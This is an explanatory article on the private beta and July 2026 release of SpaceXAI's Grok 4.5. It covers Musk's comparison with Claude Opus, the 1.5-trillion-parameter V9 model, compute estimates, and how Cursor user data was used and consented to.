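# Grok 4.5 and its private beta at SpaceX and Tesla

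## What Musk announced and who was involved

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. It was developed by SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence unit of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX. The unit was called xAI until July 2026. Musk announced the model on the social network X on 28 June 2026, while SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker he also runs, were testing it privately. SpaceXAI released it to the public on 8 July. Its rivals include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, and Musk compared it with Claude Opus in his announcement.

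### The post of 28 June

The Indian news agency IANS reported Musk's post about two hours after it went up, in a story that Prokerala ran as *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The story quoted two sentences from the post. In the first, Musk said Grok 4.5 was in private beta, a trial of unfinished software by invited users, at SpaceX and Tesla. He described it as "based on our 1.5T V9 foundation model", with data from Cursor, an AI code editor, "added in supplemental training". V9 is the company's name for the general model underlying Grok 4.5, and 1.5T stands for 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the second quoted sentence, Musk compared Grok 4.5 with Opus: "Early evals show performance close to, perhaps exceeding Opus."

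According to IANS, which paraphrased the rest of the announcement, Musk added that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still improving the model, and that Grok Build, the company's software for running the model as a coding assistant, was becoming more effective. He thanked the teams involved and promised new models, "completely trained from scratch", every month for the rest of the year.

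The comparison with Opus had the least support of these claims. Musk did not name the "evals" (tests), give any scores, or say who ran them or which version of Opus they used. He did qualify the comparison with the words "early" and "perhaps".

Musk's post went up at 10:50 UTC on Sunday 28 June, which was 6:50 a.m. in New York and 3:50 a.m. in California. The date IANS reported from New Delhi is therefore also correct for the United States. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, a reprint of the IANS story, links to the post, and the time comes from the post's ID number, in which X encodes the time of posting.

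The first reports added much of their detail to Musk's post. IANS supplied the words "Anthropic" and "Claude"; Musk wrote only "Opus", though few readers could have taken it for anything else. IANS also called the trial the "first confirmed deployment" of the model within Musk's companies. It reported that V9 was about three times the size of v8-small, the model then running Grok on X, and that updates after May had pointed to a public release in mid-June. Free Press Journal dropped Musk's "perhaps" in the summary above its reprint, writing that the system "reportedly rivals Claude Opus".

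Smaller sites added further details. Noqta (2026) reported that the beta was limited to engineering and manufacturing teams, although Musk had named only the two companies. AskFuzz (2026) described V9 as a 50% increase from a one-trillion-parameter "Grok 4.4". This does not necessarily contradict the threefold increase in the IANS story, since the two comparisons use different predecessors, but neither figure comes from the June post.

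### The companies

The private beta at SpaceX was an in-house trial, because SpaceX owned both xAI, which develops Grok, and X, where Musk announced the model. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX's share of that valuation at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. From then on, Grok, X and the data centres behind them formed what SpaceX calls its AI segment.

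SpaceX had been a listed company for only sixteen days when Musk posted, having begun trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each, raising about $75 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and that the first day's closing price valued it above $2 trillion. Outside shareholders gained little say in how the company is run. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, mostly through a class of shares with ten votes each.

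xAI, which SpaceX had bought, changed its name to SpaceXAI after the announcement of Grok 4.5 and before its release. Its X account posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026). Reports from June therefore credit the model to xAI and reports from July credit it to SpaceXAI, but both names refer to the same developer.

Tesla is not part of this group. It is a listed company with its own shareholders, and The Online Citizen's *SpaceX shares surge 19% in record-breaking $75 billion Nasdaq debut* (2026) counted Musk's Tesla and SpaceX stakes separately when adding up his fortune. Tesla is connected to Grok 4.5 through Musk, who is chief executive of both Tesla and SpaceX. The beta at Tesla therefore gave a different company, though hardly an independent one, access to an unreleased SpaceX product.

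SpaceX was in the process of buying Cursor, the other outside firm in the post. It had secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in April and exercised that right shortly after the flotation. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) gave the third quarter as the expected closing date, so on 28 June Cursor was still a separate business working closely with its future owner. Some July reports, including Constellation Research's, already called it a SpaceX unit. SpaceX had a clear motive to buy Cursor, which makes software that helps programmers write code with AI. The Next Web's *Musk's SpaceXAI ships 'Opus-class' Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Musk had said earlier in the year that his AI unit had fallen behind on coding.

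SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, whose model Musk used as the benchmark for Grok 4.5, but also leases computing capacity to it and to Google. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on that same capacity, according to Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the July release. Axios noted that the company may eventually have to choose between renting out its machines and using them to train its own models.

### How developers build and test such a model

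A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers who build on a model pay by the token. Opus 4.8, the current Claude Opus model that June, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

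The parameters are the numbers in that calculation. Before training they are random, and so is the output. In the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The result is a foundation model, which has learned a lot about language and code but has had little practice at carrying out tasks for a user. V9 is a foundation model. When Musk promised models trained from scratch, the natural reading was that each would start again from random parameters, which is far more expensive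 than improving an existing model.

The next stage is what Musk called supplemental training. The developer continues training from the first stage's parameters on a narrower selection of data, in this case from Cursor. The aim is to make the model better at one kind of work without repeating the first stage.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. In coding, for example, it may try to fix a bug in a program and be scored on whether the program then passes its tests. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage has no natural end, and Musk wrote that it was still improving Grok 4.5 during the beta. The model that SpaceX and Tesla had in June therefore probably differed from the one that customers received in July.

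Grok Build is SpaceXAI's harness, the software that lets a model do a programmer's work. A model by itself only produces tokens. The harness gives it files and instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. For example, if the model writes a command to run a program's tests, the harness runs them and feeds the error messages back as new tokens, and the model continues from there. A better harness can improve the work without any change to the model's parameters, which is why Musk could list Grok Build's progress separately from the model's.

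Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on coding tasks also depend on the harness, and often on how much computation the model may use before it answers, so two honest testers can get different scores for the same model. Many developers also publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Anthropic calls its version a system card and issued one with Opus 4.8.

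### From V9 to the public release

Musk announced the end of V9's training on 25 May. Anthropic's releases over the next six weeks affect how to read the comparison with Opus.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Musk announces that V9 has finished training |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a stronger model |
| 12 June | SpaceX shares start trading; Anthropic suspends Fable 5 after a US government order |
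| 28 June | Musk announces the private beta of Grok 4.5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 goes back on sale |
| 6 July | xAI becomes SpaceXAI |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5 to the public |

The news of the beta came 34 days after the news about V9, and the public release followed ten days later. Grok 4.5 missed the mid-June date given in the earlier updates by about three weeks.

### Which Opus?

Anthropic had been updating its Opus line of models quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists version 4.1 from August 2025, 4.5 from November, 4.6 from February 2026, 4.7 from April and 4.8 from 28 May. Performance close to "Opus" could therefore mean matching Opus 4.5 or matching Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released half a year later.

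Most readers of Musk's 28 June post would have taken "Opus" to mean Opus 4.8, then the strongest Claude on general sale, above the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 earlier that month, but three days later, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had only ever been available to a small group of partners, and the government had let some American organisations have it back two days before Musk's post. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so Opus 4.8 was the second-strongest Claude on general sale when the public could first try Grok 4.5.

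Musk's statements in July did not settle which version of Opus he had meant in June. He again called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" without giving a number, while the company's own chart compared it with Opus 4.8 and showed it ahead on several benchmarks. But Martin Peers, writing in The Information, quoted Musk describing the model as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7, though much faster. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after 4.7. According to a customer quoted on Anthropic's product page, it beat all earlier Opus models on CursorBench, Cursor's coding benchmark, at every effort level, the setting that governs how much computation the model spends on a task. If Musk had 4.7 in mind in June, he was claiming less than his readers probably understood.

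Anthropic has since added Opus 5 to the line and describes it as a "step-change improvement", so comparing Grok 4.5 with the current Opus holds it to a higher standard than Musk did in his June post. The fairest comparison is with Opus 4.8, which was the newest version when he wrote the post and the one SpaceXAI used in its own chart.

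## The V9 foundation model and its 1.5 trillion parameters

Musk gave V9's size as 1.5 trillion parameters. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), the launch post of 8 July, gives no parameter count, and neither does the description of training in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). ApX's *Grok 4.5*, an entry in a directory of models, lists the number as "Undisclosed". The main support for the figure outside Musk's posts comes from Cursor's chief executive, who described a model of the same size before the release.

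A parameter count measures a model's size and largely determines how much memory the model needs. It is a poor guide to quality, which also depends on how much text the model was trained on, how good that text was, and the later stages of training. For a model like V9, it is also a poor guide to computation, because the model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

### Total and active parameters

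Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the model as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such a model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer revises. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. A conventional, or "dense", model has one feed-forward network per layer, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

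In a common version of the design, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a grid of its own parameters, which yields one score s for each expert. It keeps the few highest scores and discards the others. It then converts the remaining scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of expert i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(sⱼ) over the chosen experts j)

The layer runs only the chosen experts and adds up their outputs in proportion to these weights. For example, if the router picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The router may pick a different pair for the next token, or for the same token in the next layer. The router and the experts learn how to divide the work during training, and developers do not normally assign the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise a few experts could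 end up with most of the tokens.

xAI's first public model had this design too. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters and eight experts, of which the router chose two for each token. If all the parameters sat in the experts, each token would use a quarter of them, or about 79 billion. The true number is somewhat higher, because every token also uses the attention parameters and other shared parts. The experts usually dominate the total, as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes in its account of training an earlier coding model.

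A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count includes every expert, while its active count includes only the shared parts and the chosen experts. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A dense model with 1.5 trillion parameters would therefore need about 3 trillion operations per token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size with 50 billion active parameters would need about 100 billion, one thirtieth as many.

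Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor gives an active parameter count for Grok 4.5 in its launch post. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, lists the active share of several models whose developers publish their parameter counts: 3.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro (49 billion of 1.6 trillion), 9.4% for a Qwen 3 model and 28% for the older Mixtral 8x22B. Applied to V9, those shares would give a wide range, from about 46 billion to 420 billion active parameters.

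Cursor charges $2 per million input tokens for Grok 4.5 and $0.50 for Composer 2.5, a model of about one trillion parameters. Grok 4.5 therefore has about 1.5 times as many total parameters but costs four times as much per input token. The price gap is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 has more active parameters, since a higher profit margin would also help explain it.

### Memory for the weights

The space that parameters, also called weights, take up depends on how precisely the computer stores each one. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, 1.5 trillion weights take up 1.5 terabytes. Using 4 bits per weight halves that to 0.75 terabytes but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

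These models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on Nvidia's GB300 systems, in which each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. Even at 4 bits per parameter, V9 is too large to fit on one such GPU. The table gives the minimum number of GPUs needed to hold the weights of V9 and, for comparison, of its 0.5-trillion-parameter predecessor, V8-small.

| Bits per weight | V9 (1.5 trillion) | GB300 GPUs | V8-small (0.5 trillion) | GB300 GPUs |
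|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 TB | 11 | 1 TB | 4 |
| 8 | 1.5 TB | 6 | 0.5 TB | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 TB | 3 | 0.25 TB | 1 |

The mixture-of-experts design does not reduce these numbers. The operator normally keeps every expert in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token. A working service also needs memory for each user's conversation, and operators often spread a model over more GPUs than the minimum to make it faster.

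Training takes far more memory than running the finished model because the computer must also store the pending change to each weight and a record of recent changes. A common training recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter. For V9, that would come to 24 terabytes, more than the roughly 20.7 terabytes in a full GB300 rack of 72 GPUs.

### From V8-small to V9

Musk compared the two models in May. BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reported that he found serious faults in the quality, coverage and proportions of V8-small's training data. "Proportions" means how much of the text is of each kind, such as code or casual conversation. Coinlive, relaying the news service Odaily, reported that V9 improved on V8 in data cleaning and training methods as well as in size, and that the early results Musk praised did not yet reflect the Cursor data.

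Musk's criticism of the older model is fairly credible because chief executives rarely list the defects of a product still on sale, although he had an interest in making the new model look good by comparison. The company changed the data and methods while tripling the number of parameters, and it has not published a test that changes only one of these. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of any improvement came from the extra trillion parameters.

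The two models also suit different hardware. V8-small ran on Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs, according to Coinlive, and the company optimised V9 for the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB300. Memory may be one reason. A typical server with eight H100 GPUs, the standard Hopper chip, has 640 gigabytes, enough for V8-small at 8 bits per weight. V9 at the same precision would need three such servers, and exchanging data between servers is slower than within one. A GB300 rack has 72 closely linked GPUs, with enough combined memory to hold V9 many times over. Blackwell chips can also calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot. The reports of Musk's posts do not specify which of these features the company designed for.

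SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.5 at 80 tokens per second. When the model went on sale, the company was not yet using the software it had written to run models efficiently on the GB300, according to *xAI发布Grok 4.5* (钟, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168. Musk expected that software to double the speed.

### The spring roadmap

In April, Musk planned to reach 1.5 trillion parameters in two steps. According to ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models*, Grok 4.3 entered beta on 17 April with 0.5 trillion parameters, Grok 4.4 would follow in early May with 1 trillion, and Grok 4.5 would arrive three weeks later with 1.5 trillion. gentic.news reported similar sizes and intervals from a post by the user kimmonismus, without confirmation from xAI.

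If Musk's figure is right, Grok 4.5 arrived at the planned size, but about six weeks late. The roadmap had customers using it in late May, but V9 only finished the first stage of its training then. Grok 4.4 seems to have been dropped. SpaceXAI's model card compares Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 and has no results for a version in between, which casts doubt on June reports that V9 was 50% larger than a Grok 4.4 already in use. The threefold increase over V8-small is the better comparison because people were actually using that model.

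The missing step may also make the improvement look larger, because customers got a tripling in size, better data and new training methods in a single release. Grok 4.5 scored 1,535 points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 1,085 for Grok 4.3.

### Training data

SpaceXAI's launch post describes three ways the company prepared the text. Deduplication removes repeated copies, which waste computation and encourage a model to memorise passages. Quality scoring rates documents so that the developer can drop the worst or use the best more often. Domain-focused selection adjusts the share of each subject, and SpaceXAI emphasised code, science, engineering and mathematics. These steps address the faults that Musk found in V8-small's data, but SpaceXAI did not publish each subject's share or say how much text it removed.

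The model card gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining, the first stage of training. The sources it lists are public data, data the company generated itself, and other material the company had secured the rights to.

The European Union requires more detail. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company filed under its legal name, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. xAI ticked all six types of source on the form:

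- public datasets
- material licensed from rights holders or obtained privately from others
- pages collected by its own web crawler
- data from users of Grok and the company's other services
- synthetic data, which its own AI models generated
- material that xAI and outside contributors created for training

The figure of 10 trillion tokens is a minimum, because the highest of the form's three size bands has no upper limit. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven of these filings and finds six in the top band. One of the six is for SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, a five-hundredth of V9's reported size. The filing therefore cannot show whether xAI used more text than its competitors, or even more than the makers of some very small models.

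The dates in the EU summary also differ from those in the model card. xAI's crawler collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026, five months past the pretraining cutoff. V9's training had ended by 25 May, so pages from June could only have been added at a later stage. The EU summary most likely covers every stage of Grok 4.5's training, while the January 2026 cutoff applies only to the foundation model. If so, the 10 trillion tokens include some that V9 was not trained on.

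The filing gives little detail on copyright. EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right, and the form has a field for how a developer respects such reservations. xAI wrote that it "respects opt-out signals", but its only example was users of X who had opted out of training. It did not name a protocol that a newspaper or publisher could use to opt out, and it described the websites it crawled only by type, such as patent databases and community sites. Rights holders therefore could not tell from the filing whether xAI had used a particular work. A coalition of 38 creators' and rights holders' organisations has made a similar complaint about the EU's rules in general, according to Maynard.

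xAI also reported that it had not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that covers copyright. Maynard found no other provider in the comparison that had filed the summary without signing the code.

### Cursor's 1.5-trillion-parameter model

SpaceXAI's launch post gives the hardware for Grok 4.5 as "tens of thousands" of GB300 GPUs. Cursor had reportedly given a larger number a few weeks earlier, when it presented a new model at its Compile conference. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* reported that the model had roughly 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, expected to release it within weeks.

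On 18 May, a week before Musk announced that V9 had finished training, Cursor wrote that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch at Colossus 2, one of the SpaceX group's data centres. That model was almost certainly Grok 4.5. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Cursor engineer, also describes a move from adapting other companies' open models to full pretraining on SpaceX's machines, with a new model close to release. When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor presented it as a joint product and called Composer 2.5 its "previous model", so there was probably no separate model of the same size between the two.

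The GPU numbers may differ because Truell was counting in H100-equivalents, the unit Cursor's May post used for the capacity of Colossus 2. This unit converts newer chips into the number of H100s that could do the same work. A GB300 GPU performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so 40,000 of them would equal 100,000 H100s. Neither company has confirmed this explanation. Machine Heart also reported that training was still under way, which fits the later stages better than V9's pretraining.

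If the two models are the same, Truell's figure supports Musk's, though SpaceX was about to own Truell's company, a partner in the project. Truell also said the new model was about as large as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both supposedly under 2 trillion parameters. Some observers asked for evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish these sizes, and Digital Applied calls its figure of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-5.5 a rumour.

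### Training compute

The computation that goes into pretraining follows a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 consists of two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

V9's active parameter count and token count both have to be assumed. The table uses active counts of 50 billion (close to DeepSeek V4-Pro's share), 150 billion (close to Qwen's) and 375 billion (the quarter that Grok-1's design would suggest). It uses token counts of 15 trillion and 60 trillion, chosen to be above the minimum in the EU filing.

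| Assumed active parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 60 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 150 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 375 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The highest result in the table is 30 times the lowest, although every cell describes a model with 1.5 trillion total parameters. Only the highest result exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in its records to exceed that level.

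Estimates based on the hardware are higher. If SpaceXAI ran 50,000 GB300 GPUs for 60 days at 35% of each GPU's theoretical speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any figure in the table. With half as many GPUs for half as long, it would fall to 5.7 × 10²⁵. Both GPU counts fit "tens of thousands", and SpaceXAI has not published how long the training took or how efficiently the chips ran.

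A third estimate can be made from Cursor's May post, which put the new model's total compute at ten times that of Composer 2.5. One outside estimate, from elie (2026) in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, is that Composer 2.5's compute could have trained a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the new model at 6.7 × 10²⁶. If all of that had gone into pretraining a model with 150 billion active parameters, it would have been enough for more than 700 trillion tokens, an implausible amount of text. Either the estimate for Composer 2.5 is too high, V9 has many more active parameters, or much of the compute went to reinforcement learning and other work outside pretraining.

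Estimates can be more precise when a developer publishes the right numbers. Epoch AI rates its figure for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, as high-precision because it could use the parameter count and dataset size. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, which rests on comparisons with other models, as speculative. For V9, the active parameter count and the number of tokens processed in pretraining, including any repeats, would be enough for a more precise estimate.

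## What the Cursor data is and how it was used

Musk said Grok 4.5 was trained partly on data from Cursor. Developers use Cursor to write code by hand or by instructing an agent, a language model that can read and change files and run commands. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that every request passes through the company's servers, even when a developer uses their own account with a model's maker. Cursor can therefore record both the code and how developers and agents arrive at it.

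### What a code editor records

If users allow it, Cursor may store and train on their codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets and "other code data and actions". The companies have not published a sample of the records they used for Grok 4.5, but an invented bug fix can illustrate what one could contain. Suppose a booking website stores each concert date as midnight in Universal Time. That is still the previous evening in Brazil, so Brazilian customers see the concert listed a day early.

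| Step | What the record could contain |
|---|---|
| Request | The developer types "concert dates are a day off for some people" |
| Files read | The agent searches the project for "date" and opens four files |
| First edit | The agent adds one day to every date before the site displays it |
| Command | The agent runs the project's tests |
| Error | A test fails because customers in London now see the concert a day late |
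| Second edit | The agent removes the extra day and displays all dates in Universal Time |
| Command | The agent runs the tests again, and they pass |
| Decision | The developer keeps the edit but deletes a comment the agent had added |

The finished code contains only the second edit, perhaps a single changed line. A model trained on that line learns one way to display a date. The full record also links a vague complaint to the file that caused it, and includes a plausible repair that failed, the error message that revealed the failure and the next step. The deleted comment is a small piece of evidence about what developers don't want. Public code repositories often keep earlier versions of a program, but usually only those someone chose to save, so most of the searching and failed attempts are missing.

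These records are not always good examples. A developer in a hurry may keep a bad edit, or reject a good one after changing plans. The agent may also have been another company's model, since Cursor sells access to several. A model trained to imitate that agent will pick up its bad habits along with its good ones.

### Trillions of tokens

Cursor wrote in its launch post that training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" on how users work with codebases and software tools. If the bug fix above took 20,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would hold 50 million such sessions. The real number per trillion is probably lower, because some of the data may be ordinary code from users' projects. Cursor wrote that the model learned from "existing software" as well as from the exchanges between developers and agents.

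In a footnote to the model card, SpaceXAI describes the data as "anonymized Cursor workflow data" for improving coding and agentic performance. It does not explain how the data was anonymised. Software can remove most names, email addresses and passwords, but code is harder to disguise because product names, internal web addresses and comments can all reveal which company wrote it. An unusual algorithm may also be a trade secret even with no name attached.

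### How supplemental training works

Supplemental training uses the same method as pretraining but usually changes the parameters less. Developers often mix in general text because a model that trains only on code can get worse at other things. Cursor wrote that it used a broader mix for Grok 4.5 than for Composer 2.5, adding science and mathematics problems, research papers and other office work.

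Recorded sessions also let the developer choose which tokens the model should learn to produce. A common way to do this is to give each token a weight m, which is 1 if it counts and 0 if it does not:

average penalty = −(sum of mₜ × log pₜ) ÷ (sum of mₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position t. In the bug fix, the trainer could set m to 0 for the error message, since the model needs to read such messages but not write them. Setting m to 0 for the first edit as well would let the model learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. The trainer could also leave out every session in which the developer rejected the result. SpaceXAI has not published its choices.

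In reinforcement learning, the model would try to repair the booking website itself instead of learning from a record of someone else's attempt, as it does in supplemental training. It could find a better solution than the recorded one, but each attempt takes much more computation than training on a finished record.

The model card lists four training stages: pretraining, "targeted midtraining", supervised fine-tuning (training on selected example answers) and reinforcement learning. The Cursor data most likely went into midtraining, because fine-tuning normally uses far less than a trillion tokens. Some sessions may also have served as fine-tuning examples.

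The amount of computation needed to train on trillions of "supplemental" tokens is plausible, though the word may sound too modest for that much data. Training a model with 150 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula for training compute, or about 11 hours on 50,000 GB300 GPUs running at 35% of their theoretical speed. Even 5 trillion tokens and 375 billion active parameters would take only about three days, well within the 34 days between Musk's announcements of V9 and the beta.

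That gap probably also explains an apparent conflict between Musk's posts in May. BASENOR's *xAI Acquires Cursor for $60B* reported him saying that a large volume of Cursor data was going into the model during training. According to Coinlive's report of another post, the early results he praised did not yet reflect that data. Both can be true if SpaceXAI tested V9 before training it further on the Cursor data, the order Musk's June post implies. The posts would conflict only if he meant that V9's pretraining had already included the data. It is likely but unconfirmed that the testing came first, because BASENOR is a weak source for Musk's exact wording. Its headline announced a purchase that SpaceX had not yet made.

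The published results don't show how much the Cursor data helped. The scores in the model card are for the finished model unless SpaceXAI notes otherwise, and the card includes no comparison of V9 before and after this stage.

### What Cursor had learned from Composer

Cursor had been training its own coding models for less than a year when it began working with SpaceX. In April 2026, Cursor wrote that it had released the first of these models, Composer, less than six months earlier. Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer, and Composer 2, released in March, added further pretraining.

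Composer 2.5 followed in May. The newsletter The Batch described its training in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot had made public, and continued pretraining it on a large collection of code. It then used reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its harness, rewarding answers for being short and elegant as well as correct. When the model misused a tool, the team added a written hint about better options and trained it on the corrected action. Cursor also created 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2, many of them harder.

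Composer 2.5 had 32 billion active parameters. On an index of coding tests run by Artificial Analysis, it scored 63 in Cursor's harness, compared with 67 for Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's harness at the highest effort setting. Cursor had come fairly close to a recent Opus with a smaller model that it had not pretrained itself. This makes Musk's June comparison more believable, but it is not evidence about Grok 4.5. It also does not show how much user data helps, because Cursor did not disclose what went into Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning.

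Grok 4.5 followed a similar sequence, with V9 in place of Kimi. Cursor promised in its launch post to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release new models of that size, though some readers took Grok 4.5 for Composer's replacement. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter review, said the Composer line was apparently dead.

### How SpaceX got access

SpaceX and Cursor announced their partnership on 21 April 2026. SiliconANGLE reported in *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work. Cursor wrote in its announcement that a shortage of computing power had held back training and that it would now use xAI's Colossus data centres. The announcement did not mention user data.

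Cursor's data was a large part of its appeal to SpaceX. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* predicted that the "vast swaths of data" would help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In May, xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, told employees to limit their dealings with Cursor staff to what the technical partnership required, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026). Competition law generally requires companies that plan to merge to operate separately until the deal closes.

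SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor on 16 June in an all-share deal, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), an announcement by Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 more than five weeks earlier, so its access to the data must have depended on the April partnership.

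### Privacy settings and consent

A setting called Privacy Mode determines whether Cursor may train on a user's work. When it is off, the company may use the data listed above to improve its features and "train our models". When it is on, Cursor promises not to train on customer data, and its agreements with the makers of the models it offers bar them from keeping or training on that data. However, if automatic checks flag a conversation for suspected abuse, the model's maker or Cursor may store it for investigation.

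Users choose their Privacy Mode setting when they create an account, and they can get it wrong. Laura Martisiute, who writes privacy guides, admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026) that she allowed training by accident. If Cursor followed its terms, the trillions of tokens came only from people who had Privacy Mode off, but some of them may not have chosen that deliberately. Some may also have been working on code that belonged to an employer or client.

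It is less clear whether these users had agreed to help train Grok. In February 2026, Cursor stated in its Slack app directory entry that with Privacy Mode off it might store some data to improve its product, "but never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was still a third party when it released Grok 4.5. Cursor could argue that Grok 4.5 is one of "our models", because it describes Grok 4.5 as a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The entry is also a summary rather than a contract. Still, a user who relied on it would have had little reason to expect their work to go into a model that another company trained and sold.

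Cursor changed its terms on 15 July, a week after the launch. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' legal documents, the new version removed Cursor's permission to share prompts and limited usage data with a model's maker when a user selected that model. It also removed the exemption from such sharing for accounts created before 15 October 2025, and added SpaceXAI to the companies whose data-retention policies users should consult. ConductAtlas rated the change as minor, and by September the basic rule on training was the same as before.

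The purchase drew objections before it closed. In June, the technology writer Christopher Penn found Cursor's terms considerably stronger than xAI's for customers without an enterprise contract. In *Warning*, Penn (2026) urged people with private data in Cursor to switch products and request deletion before the deal closed. Deletion would keep the data out of later models, but could not easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it. HFS Research's *SpaceX takes market money and buys Cursor* advised companies to check whether Cursor could pass on what it knew about them. After the deal closed, Onyx Digital's *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, a post on a small blog, asked SpaceX and Cursor which categories of data made up the trillions of tokens.

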